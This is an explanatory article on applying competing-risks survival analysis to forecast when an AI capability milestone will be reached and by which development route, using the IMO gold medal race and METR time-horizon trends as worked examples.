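# Forecasting when an AI capability milestone will be reached when several development routes could reach it first

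## The basic terms: dates, routes and competing events

An AI capability milestone is a stated threshold of ability, with a rule for deciding when a system has reached it. For example, "An AI system does a software engineer's job for a month without help" would be a milestone once somebody had set the rule for judging it. Developers can often approach such a threshold in more than one way. They might scale up today's models, find a new way for machines to learn, or copy the wiring of a brain into software (brain emulation). Each of these is a route, meaning a line of development that could reach the milestone without the others succeeding. Because any route could get there first, a forecast has to cover both when the milestone will first be reached and which route will reach it.

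Statisticians have long studied races of this kind in survival analysis, and the part of the field that deals with several possible endings is called competing risks. Doctors use it for patients who may die of cancer or of heart disease, and engineers use it for machines that can break in several ways. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the engineering side to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable rates. Those insurers could count many ships and lives, whereas an AI forecaster has a single history in which the milestone has not yet happened. The numbers that go into the forecaster's formulas are therefore mostly judgements, but the formulas can still keep those judgements consistent with one another.

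### Three questions about one milestone

Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if no other route could reach the milestone first, current methods would have a 50% chance of reaching it within about seven years. On the same assumption, she gives a new learning method a 50% chance within about seventeen years. A minister asks her when the milestone will be reached.

Her forecast should probably be earlier than seven years, the earlier of the two dates, because the new method will sometimes reach the milestone first when current methods are slow. Averaging the two dates to get twelve years is clearly wrong, because a second way to succeed cannot delay the first success as long as work on the new method takes nothing away from the old one.

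Part of her difficulty is that "when will it arrive?" can stand for any of these questions:

- When will any route succeed?
- Which route will be first, and by when?
- When would a given route succeed if nothing else came first?

Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, separated the same questions for a trial of oestrogen therapy in men with prostate cancer, some of whom die of heart disease instead. A researcher can estimate a man's risk of dying from any cause, his risk of dying of prostate cancer in the world as it is, where heart disease may kill him first, or his risk of dying of prostate cancer if no other cause could kill him. The third risk is always at least as high as the second, and can be much higher.

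In the trial, "any cause" covers every possible ending, but an AI forecast also has to allow for a halt, meaning an event such as a long ban or a catastrophe that stops progress on every route. A halt does not count as an arrival, because no route has reached the milestone.

Trained researchers also confuse these questions. In *Competing risks and the clinical community*, Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011) reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals of patients who faced more than one serious outcome. They found problems with how competing risks were handled in 35 of them. Of those 35, 24 included curves that make sense only as answers to the "if nothing else came first" question, and only under strong assumptions.

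### A machine that can fail in two ways

A washing machine can fail because its electronics burn out or because a bearing wears through. Whichever happens first puts the machine out of use, so nobody learns when the other fault would have occurred.

Real data of this shape appear in ReliaSoft's *Competing Failure Modes*, a software vendor's page that reproduces a textbook data set by the statisticians William Meeker and Luis Escobar. It lists 30 units, each of which could fail in a mode labelled s or a mode labelled w. Observation stopped at time 300. Sorting the failures into three equal periods gives this:

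| Period | Running at the start | Failed by s | Failed by w | Share of running units lost to s | Share of running units lost to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 15% | 10% |
| 200 to 300 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 13% | 33% |

The last two columns are rough hazards. A *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at this instant and may change at the next. The denominator is the number of units still running, so the five failures by w in the last period are divided by 15, giving a third, rather than by the original 30. Statisticians call these cause-specific hazards because each column counts only one kind of failure among units that have so far had neither kind. For AI milestones, the matching term is *route-specific hazard*,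 the hazard that one named route reaches the milestone, given that nothing has yet reached the milestone or stopped it from being reached.

The *survival probability* is the chance that none of the competing events has happened by a given time. Here it falls from 100% to 67% at time 100, to 50% at time 200 and to 27% at time 300. For an AI milestone, "survival" means that no route has succeeded and no halt has occurred.

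Eight units were still running when observation stopped. Their failure times are *censored*, meaning we know only that they lie beyond 300. Standard methods assume that the reason observation ended is unrelated to when the event would have happened. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) states this assumption for clinical data. The assumption is safe here because observation ended for every unit at the same preset time. If an AI milestone has not been reached, today's date censors the arrival times of all its routes in the same way.

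A unit that failed by s at time 13 has suffered a *competing event*, one that prevents another event from happening, or from happening first. Like the eight survivors, this unit has not failed by w, but they still could and it never will. Young and colleagues point out that after a patient has a competing event, the future record of the event of interest is fully known and is always zero.

For AI routes, the definition of a competing event must include events that prevent a route from reaching the milestone first, as well as those that prevent it from reaching the milestone at all. If current methods reach the milestone, a new learning method may well reach it some years later, but it can no longer be first. A permanent halt to AI development before either route succeeds would prevent the new method from reaching the milestone at all.

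The *cumulative incidence* of an event is the probability that it has happened by a given date, before any competing event. By time 300, it was 50% for s (15 of 30 units) and 23% for w (7 of 30). The other 27% of units were still running. The three percentages add up to 100% because every unit is in exactly one of these states.

An event's cumulative incidence depends on its own hazard and the hazards of competing events. Koller and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary drug trial in which the drug halves the hazard of death from the target disease and leaves the hazard of death from other causes unchanged. The cumulative incidence of death from other causes rises because more patients live long enough to die from them. Similarly, a forecaster who becomes more pessimistic about current methods should raise her estimate of the chance that a new method comes first, even if she has learned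 nothing about the new method.

The *stand-alone probability* is the chance that an event would happen by a date if no other event could come first. For w, this is the share of units that would have worn out by time 300 if s had never occurred. One way to estimate it is to multiply the shares that escaped w in each period, 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.67, which leaves 60% unharmed and so gives a stand-alone probability of 40%. The same calculation done failure by failure, instead of in blocks of 100, gives 44%. Both figures are close to double the 23% of units that actually wore out.

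The 44% assumes that the 15 units lost to s were as prone to w as the others, which these data cannot confirm. Perhaps the units that burned out early were badly made and would have worn out early as well. Koller and colleagues add that the answer depends on how one imagines the rival event being eliminated. If lung cancer deaths ended because people stopped smoking, there would also be fewer heart attacks, which would not be true if they ended because of a new chemotherapy. A forecaster who asks when a new learning method would succeed "without" current methods faces the same ambiguity. Researchers and money may move to the new method if current methods reach a technical limit, but a government restriction on large computing clusters may hold back the new method too.

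### The same terms in symbols

Shen and Chen (2025), in *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator*, give a compact version of the standard set-up. Every possible ending k has its own date T_k. Only the earliest of them, T, can be observed, together with a label D for the event that produced it. If observation stops before T, the record holds the stopping time and the label "censored". In this notation:

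- The survival probability is S(t) = P(T > t).
- The route-specific hazard h_k(t) is P(t ≤ T < t + Δ and D = k, given T ≥ t) divided by Δ, as the time step Δ shrinks towards zero.
- The cumulative incidence is F_k(t) = P(T ≤ t and D = k).
- The stand-alone probability is G_k(t) = P(T_k ≤ t), where T_k is the date event k would have if nothing else could come first.

The cumulative incidences of all the events add up to 1 − S(t), so each one levels off below 1 if any competing event has a chance of happening first. G_k can still rise to 1.

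Some statisticians prefer not to use the separate dates T_k. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, give three objections. Researchers cannot in general infer from data on first events how the dates depend on one another. They can observe only the earliest date. It is also doubtful that the dates help answer the questions researchers started with. The paper instead favors working with the hazards alone, assuming only that a patient is at risk of each event until one occurs. This is good advice for estimating risks from patient records, but AI forecasters can't follow it completely. An expert on one route often has its stand-alone date in mind when she gives a forecast, and a funder needs that date to decide whether a neglected route is worth backing. Forecasters do need to label the date as stand-alone and state what they assume about the other routes.

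### From a hazard to a date: the running example

The simplest hazard is one that never changes. Take a hazard of 0.10 a year and ask for the chance that the event has not happened after ten years. Treating each year as one step with a 10% chance gives 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 34.9%. Monthly steps give 36.6%. As the steps shrink, the answer settles at exp(−0.10 × 10), which is 36.8%. For any constant hazard h, the probability that the event has happened by year t is

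1 − exp(−h t)

and the median, the date by which the event has even odds of having happened, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 / h. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the same engineering handbook, gives both formulas, along with a mean waiting time of 1 / h. The mean is always later than the median here, because a few very long waits pull it up. A forecaster who starts from a median can run the formula backwards: even odds within seven years imply a hazard of 0.693 / 7, or about 0.10 a year.

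The running example has three events. Route A stands for current methods, route B for a new learning method, and the halt is permanent. All the hazards are invented. The table treats each event as if the other two could not happen:

| Event | Hazard per year | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A succeeds | 0.10 | 9.5% | 63% | 86% | 6.9 years |
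| Route B succeeds | 0.04 | 3.9% | 33% | 55% | 17.3 years |
| Permanent halt | 0.02 | 2.0% | 18% | 33% | 34.7 years |

These are stand-alone probabilities. Calculating them from the hazards assumes that route A's hazard would still be 0.10 without route B or the threat of a halt, and likewise for the other two. The ten-year column adds up to 114%, whereas cumulative incidences can never total more than 100%. Checking the total is therefore a quick way to catch stand-alone forecasts that someone has presented as the odds of each route coming first.

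Constant hazards are a simplification for teaching. They imply that the forecaster learns nothing from waiting, so if route A has not succeeded after five years, its median is still another 6.9 years away. Few people would believe that of a research programme, where five years of steady progress ought to raise the hazard and five years of stagnation ought to lower it. Hazards change over time for machines too. In the table of 30 units, the hazard of s fell while the hazard of w rose, and NIST describes a "bathtub" curve for most products, in which the failure rate starts high, falls to a long flat stretch, and rises again as parts wear out.

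The formula needs only a small change if the hazard varies over time. NIST notes that a series of short periods, each with a constant hazard, can approximate any hazard curve. The forecaster multiplies the hazard in each period by the period's length, adds up the results, and uses the total in place of h t. Suppose route A's hazard were 0.05 a year for five years and 0.15 a year for the next five. The total is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the same as for a constant 0.10 over ten years, so the chance of success by year ten is still 63%. But the chance by year five is 22% instead of 39%, and the median is about 8 years instead of 6.9.

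## Defining the milestone and listing the routes

The forecaster should define the milestone and each route before estimating anything, because changing a definition later changes what her estimates refer to. For example, a hazard of 0.10 a year for route A means little until she has decided what counts as reaching the milestone and what counts as route A.

### Writing a milestone that any route can satisfy

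The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research organisation RAND, reports two results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A good criterion describes what the system must be able to do, not how it is built. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a question on the forecast-betting site Manifold, they average scores on ten equally weighted groups of cognitive abilities, which gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. The score does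 not depend on whether the system is a language model.

Many criteria exclude a route without meaning to, usually through a clause that somebody added for a sensible reason:

- **A required format.** In 2019 a group of computer scientists and mathematicians set up the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Entrants had to write their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. This removed arguments about marking, but it also ruled out any system that writes proofs in ordinary English.
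- **A limit on training data.** A Metaculus question about general AI asks for a good score on the SAT maths section from a system that has trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. The clause presumably guards against memorised answers. A language model trained on much of the public web would probably fail it however good it was at maths.
- **A limit on time or computing power.** A brain emulation might first run slowly on a supercomputer, so a rule that the system must fit on one server would exclude it.
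- **A robotics clause.** Sarma and colleagues note that some Metaculus questions on AGI include robotics thresholds. Software that could do every desk job would still not count until somebody had also solved robotics.

The forecaster can check each clause of the milestone's definition by asking whether a system could have the ability that matters and still fail it. If such a clause is there only to make judging easier, she can usually add an alternative, such as accepting either a Lean proof or a written proof marked by experts. She may keep an exclusion she cares about, as a minister worried about jobs might keep a limit on cost.

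Someone also has to apply the rule, possibly years later. A Manifold user, RemNi, opened the betting market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and later deleted their account. A moderator then had to piece the criteria together from old comments while betting heavily on "no". The two candidate criteria were a "drop-in remote worker" and an extreme version of the Turing test, and the moderator expected the first to be harder to satisfy.

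For the running example, suppose the milestone is a month of software engineering without help. The forecaster's rule might be to give a system twenty month-long assignments from working firms, with a calendar month for each. To pass, the system must have at least as many of its results accepted as a human engineer, judged by engineers who do not know who did the work. The rule does not restrict hardware, training data or design. Its time limit would exclude a very slow system, which seems right, since a system that took a year to do a month's work would not be doing the job.

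### Dividing up the routes

The list of routes needs as much care as the milestone. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate routes, and merge any that could not succeed alone.
2. Imagine a success by each route and ask whether outsiders would agree on which route it was. If they would not, redraw the boundary around something they can observe.
3. Decide in advance where hybrids go.
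4. Add a route called "other" and keep it on the list.

Hybrids, which combine routes, are the hardest systems to classify. One option is to count the hybrid as its own route, which works if developers are already building it as a distinct approach. Another is to remove each component in turn and credit the route whose component the system can't work without. But often both components are essential, and outsiders can rarely run the experiment. It is usually better to classify every case by one observable feature, even if the result is sometimes a little arbitrary.

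In the running example, route A's "current methods" are large neural networks that developers first train on huge amounts of text and other data. Route B is a learning method that does not start from such a network. A system that adds a new learning method to an existing language model therefore counts as route A. The forecaster's hazard of 0.04 for route B has to use this narrow definition. If she estimated it for any new learning idea, including those that improve language models, she has to estimate it again.

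"Other" covers routes that nobody has thought to list. Its probability is hard to estimate, and people tend to set it too low, but leaving it out sets it to zero. The running example leaves it out to keep the arithmetic short, so its dates for the first arrival are slightly too late.

### Are reasoning models a new route?

Reasoning models are language models that developers train further to work through a problem at length before answering. This training is largely reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Some people see reasoning models as a new paradigm, and others see them as the next stage of language models.

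There is a decent case for counting reasoning models as a new route. Their gains come from reinforcement learning and extra computing time on each answer, so a forecaster who extrapolated only the returns from training larger models on more text could have missed those gains. When OpenAI announced its 2025 Olympiad result, its researcher Alexander Wei credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", in a statement reproduced on Willison's weblog.

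But reasoning models fail the first step of the procedure. Their training starts from a language model, so if language models had been a dead end, reasoning models would have been one too. In the running example they belong in route A, and their invention is a reason to raise route A's hazard. A forecaster with a different purpose, such as studying whether text prediction alone could have reached the milestone, might still treat them as a separate route, but would have to accept that progress on one route directly advances the other.

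### Testing the procedure on a Metaculus question

Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, is entirely about routes. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. In a snapshot from around October 2024, 267 forecasters gave a median probability of 95% and a mean of 84.8% that the first AGI would be based on it.

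The question is complete, because "not deep learning" includes every alternative, listed or unlisted. Attribution is harder, because "based on" is ambiguous for hybrid systems. Most serious proposals for AGI include a neural network somewhere, and people could disagree about whether a system that paired one with a large hand-built reasoning engine was based on deep learning. Manifold's *If AI has an okay outcome because of a new paradigm* has a similar problem. It defines a new paradigm as anything other than deep learning, but also needs a separate provision for a "son-of-deep-learning".

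A new learning method might still use many-layered networks, so a success for route B could also be a success for deep learning. The 95% is therefore not the chance that route A comes first. The figure also assumes that AGI arrives, so it doesn't give a date or account for a halt. The median leaves 5% for everything else and the mean leaves about 15%, so using the mean instead of the median triples the estimated chance that some other route comes first.

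### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives a better test because the outcome is already known. School students attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours, and about 8% win gold. AI developers took two routes. In formal proof search, a system looks for a proof in a language such as Lean, and software checks it. In natural-language reasoning, a language model writes a proof in prose for people to mark.

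The routes overlap, so the forecast needs a rule for assigning hybrid systems to a route. The language in which a system writes its final proof is a good criterion, because outsiders can usually see it.

Early forecasts leaned towards the formal route. In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, about whether an AI would reach gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%. The bet allowed any route, but they took its conditions, such as the time limits, from the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for proofs in Lean. Christiano was also responding to news of a Lean prover from OpenAI.

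The formal route led for a while. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof combined a language model with the search method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs, and learned from proofs that Lean had verified. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. Both systems are hybrids that would work far less well without either component, but they count as formal under the rule because their proofs were formal. DeepMind also tried a natural-language system on the same problems and called the results promising, but gave no score.

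If the milestone depends only on points, the formal route came within one point of reaching it first. If it also requires contest conditions, the route was much further away, because people had to translate the problems by hand and the systems needed up to three days for some of them.

A year later the natural-language route reached the milestone. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a Google DeepMind model had read the problems in English, written its proofs in prose within the time limit and scored 35 points. OpenAI had claimed the same score for its own model two days earlier. The minimum score for gold that year was 35, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

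Formal systems also competed in 2025. ByteDance reported a silver-level score for its Seed-Prover. About a week after DeepMind's announcement, the start-up Harmonic said its system Aristotle had solved five problems in Lean.

| Year | System | Language of the proofs | Result | Gold began at | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians, using IMO rules |
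| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Formal | 30 | 35 | The IMO, according to ByteDance |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Formal | 5 of 6 problems | 35 | Lean's checker, according to Harmonic |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Not stated | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
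| 2026 | Celia | Not stated | 42 | 29 | Huawei's claim |

Of the two gold scores for prose proofs in 2025, only DeepMind's was officially marked. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI did not formally enter, so the IMO could not verify its result. Requiring official marking changes the date the milestone was first reached by two days, but does not change which route reached it first.

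Calling a result "official" also implies only limited checking. Luong and Lockhart state that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or process behind them. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by one of the contest's markers, describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Coordinators normally rely on confidential marking schemes and discussion with one another.

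The gold medal is a slightly inconsistent milestone because the exam's difficulty varies from year to year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. The date of the first gold therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers set. A forecaster could have tracked ability more closely by defining the milestone as solving a fixed share of a large bank of problems.

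By 2026 the medal was no longer a difficult test for AI. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, claimed perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das said that four other models had scored full marks when he gave them the problems himself. One came from Axiom Math, whose earlier prover works in Lean. Xiaohongshu calls its system a large language model, which suggests that it writes proofs in prose, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two Chinese AI models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems without an error* (2026) reports that neither Xiaohongshu nor Huawei had published full technical details.

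So the natural-language route reached the milestone first, though the formal route did not fail. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) claims that its AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam, a hard undergraduate contest, including eight within the exam time. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language and it writes the Lean version itself, which removes one of the handicaps AlphaProof had in 2024.

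### What a bad division does to the forecast

Double counting makes the forecast too early. Suppose the forecaster splits route A into "larger language models" and "reasoning models", and gives each the full hazard of 0.10 because each sounds about as promising as route A did. If she treats them as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years rises from 63% to 86% (1 − 0.37 × 0.37), and the median falls from 6.9 years to 3.5, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. If she wants to split the route, the two hazards have to add up to the original 0.10.

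Omitting a route makes the forecast date too late and inflates every listed route's chance of coming first. Someone who had listed only formal provers in 2022 might have forecast their progress well and still been wrong about the first gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The mistake would not have shown under the IMO Grand Challenge's rules, which did not count the prose proofs of 2025.

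Disputes over which route reached a milestone cause trouble after the event, when people want to know whose forecast was right. The Olympiad could easily have led to such a dispute. Luong and Lockhart say that their model worked purely in natural language, but also that its training included theorem-proving data. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) described the approach used by each company as unclear. A rule based on the language of the final proof lets outsiders settle the matter without relying on the companies' word about what the model learned from. Where even that observable feature is missing, as it seems to be for Celia, the forecaster can record the date and mark the route as unknown. She should say beforehand that she will do this, or both sides will claim the result.

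## Forecasting one route on its own

Once the forecaster has defined the milestone and listed the routes, she can forecast each route separately. She needs the probability that the route would reach the milestone on its own by each date, because combining the routes later requires the whole probability curve, not just a median date.

A forecaster's method depends on what she can measure. If a route has a record of steady progress, as current methods do, she can extend the trend until it reaches the milestone. If nobody has come close but researchers can name the missing parts, as with brain emulation, she can estimate when each part will be ready and use the latest date. She can also split success by a given date into a chain of steps and multiply their probabilities. This last method needs the least data but is probably the easiest to get badly wrong.

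### Extending a trend to a threshold

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute METR's conclusion but set out its calculation clearly. For each model, METR fits

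p = σ(β (log h − log t))

where p is the chance that the model solves a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the model's horizon, β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When t equals h, p is 50%. METR then draws a straight line through log h against the models' release dates. A straight line in logarithms means exponential growth, so its slope gives a doubling time. METR first put this at seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revised figures of 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

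To turn such a trend into a date, the forecaster needs the current horizon h₀, the doubling time D and the horizon L that counts as the milestone. The wait is

D × log₂(L / h₀)

In the running example, the milestone is a month of software engineering (about 160 working hours). Suppose today's systems have a horizon of 1.25 hours on real assignments from firms, and that horizon doubles every year. (Both numbers are invented, and the growth is much slower than METR's estimate.) The milestone is 128 times longer, which is seven doublings, so route A reaches it in seven years.

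She isn't sure about either the growth or the threshold. A month's assignment might break into separate weeks, so that a 40-hour horizon would do. Or it might demand the kind of planning that only shows up in tasks of four months. Trying three values of each gives nine arrival times in years:

| Doubling time | Threshold 40 hours | Threshold 160 hours | Threshold 640 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
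| 12 months | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 18 months | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |

In practice a computer would draw thousands of combinations, but nine are enough to show the shape of the distribution. If she weights them equally, the median is seven years, as before. Four of the nine fall within the first five years, and three more fall within the next five. The average hazard is therefore about 0.12 a year in the first period and 0.18 in the second, with no chance of arrival in the first two years. This method typically produces a hazard that starts low and rises. The running example will keep its constant hazard of 0.10 to simplify the arithmetic, but that figure overstates the chance of a very early arrival.

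An error in the doubling time can damage a forecast more than an error in the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That shift equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at METR's recent pace. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

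The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AIs than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons may reflect this easier range.

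The most serious failure, I think most forecasters would agree, is to measure one thing and set the threshold on another.

Software can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, whereas the running example requires work that engineers would accept. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports coding agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore only two or three hours in October.

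In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. His claim about current ability is better supported than his claim about its growth. OpenAI's agents did better in October on the longer tasks (35%) than in March on tasks half as long (23%), which suggests that their horizon at least doubled in seven months. Naam bases his claim of slow growth on the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and horizons at that stricter standard may well have grown less.

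### How the AI Futures Model chooses its threshold

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built the most detailed public model of this kind. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. To get a date, the forecasters must decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

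They originally decided this by choosing a time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can greatly change the forecast date. In August 2026 the group therefore added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

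Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

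The threshold is clearer here than for time horizons, but the starting value is less certain. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because keen AI users were less likely to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. With Kokotajlo's other guesses unchanged, the forecast is September 2027 if the starting uplift is 4 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

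A forecaster using the revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue rises exponentially with capability, and estimates what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

Each forecaster weights the three anchors and combines them into one forecast. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him similar dates. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for each and all three depend on the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is wrong, all three anchors will be wrong. The group acknowledges that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

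The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. Their medians for the Automated Coder moved as follows:

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% to 90% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | None | None | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

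*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the earlier dates in its April forecasts mainly to faster measured growth. The forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 after METR revised its task set and newly tested models stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold he thought an Automated Coder would need to meet, from an 80% success rate on three-year tasks to the same rate on one-year tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time and plain exponential growth, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

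The August changes came more from new methods than from new measurements. Kokotajlo moved his final answer one month earlier because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. Lifland set his later than the model's output to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%. Their earliest dates are close, but their 90% dates are forty years apart, and a long tail like Lifland's leaves far more time for another route to reach the milestone first.

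All the August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Some of the group had explicitly left out slowdowns such as government intervention, while their documentation implied they were included. A forecaster who uses the August numbers should therefore add slowdowns separately. The model also does not separate routes, so if a new learning method kept the trend going, its success would count towards the same date.

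Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

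They responded by forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecast should move earlier but keeps the chance for 2027 below 50%. Caution is warranted because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, and outsiders can't check the estimate that led everyone to change their forecasts. The estimate still suggests that the August ranges were too narrow, at least at the early end.

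### Testing the forecast of a plateau

Every trend forecast assumes that the trend will continue until it reaches the threshold. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's trend might not. They fitted the horizons of 15 leading models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at that point, so on this curve the horizon could double only once more after that date.

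Their second model splits ability into two parts, each with its own sigmoid:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part covers gains from larger models and more data, and the reasoning part covers gains from the further training that produces reasoning models. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Because the parts multiply, a new one can drive growth as an old one levels off, and the total can look like a single exponential. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that further advances as large as reasoning will keep arriving.

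This is a useful way to think about a trend, but the statistical support for it is weak. The single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. However, Ge and colleagues measured error in raw horizon length, so the few longest horizons dominate the result, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that they tested each curve on the same data they used to fit it. They offered the plateau only as a plausible alternative.

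Later measurements went against the single sigmoid. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that horizons were still doubling about every four months, which would have taken them past its ceiling by early 2026. The two-part model takes longer to test because its projection stays close to METR's until July 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the result as continued exponential growth for some capabilities and weaker performance where tasks need judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

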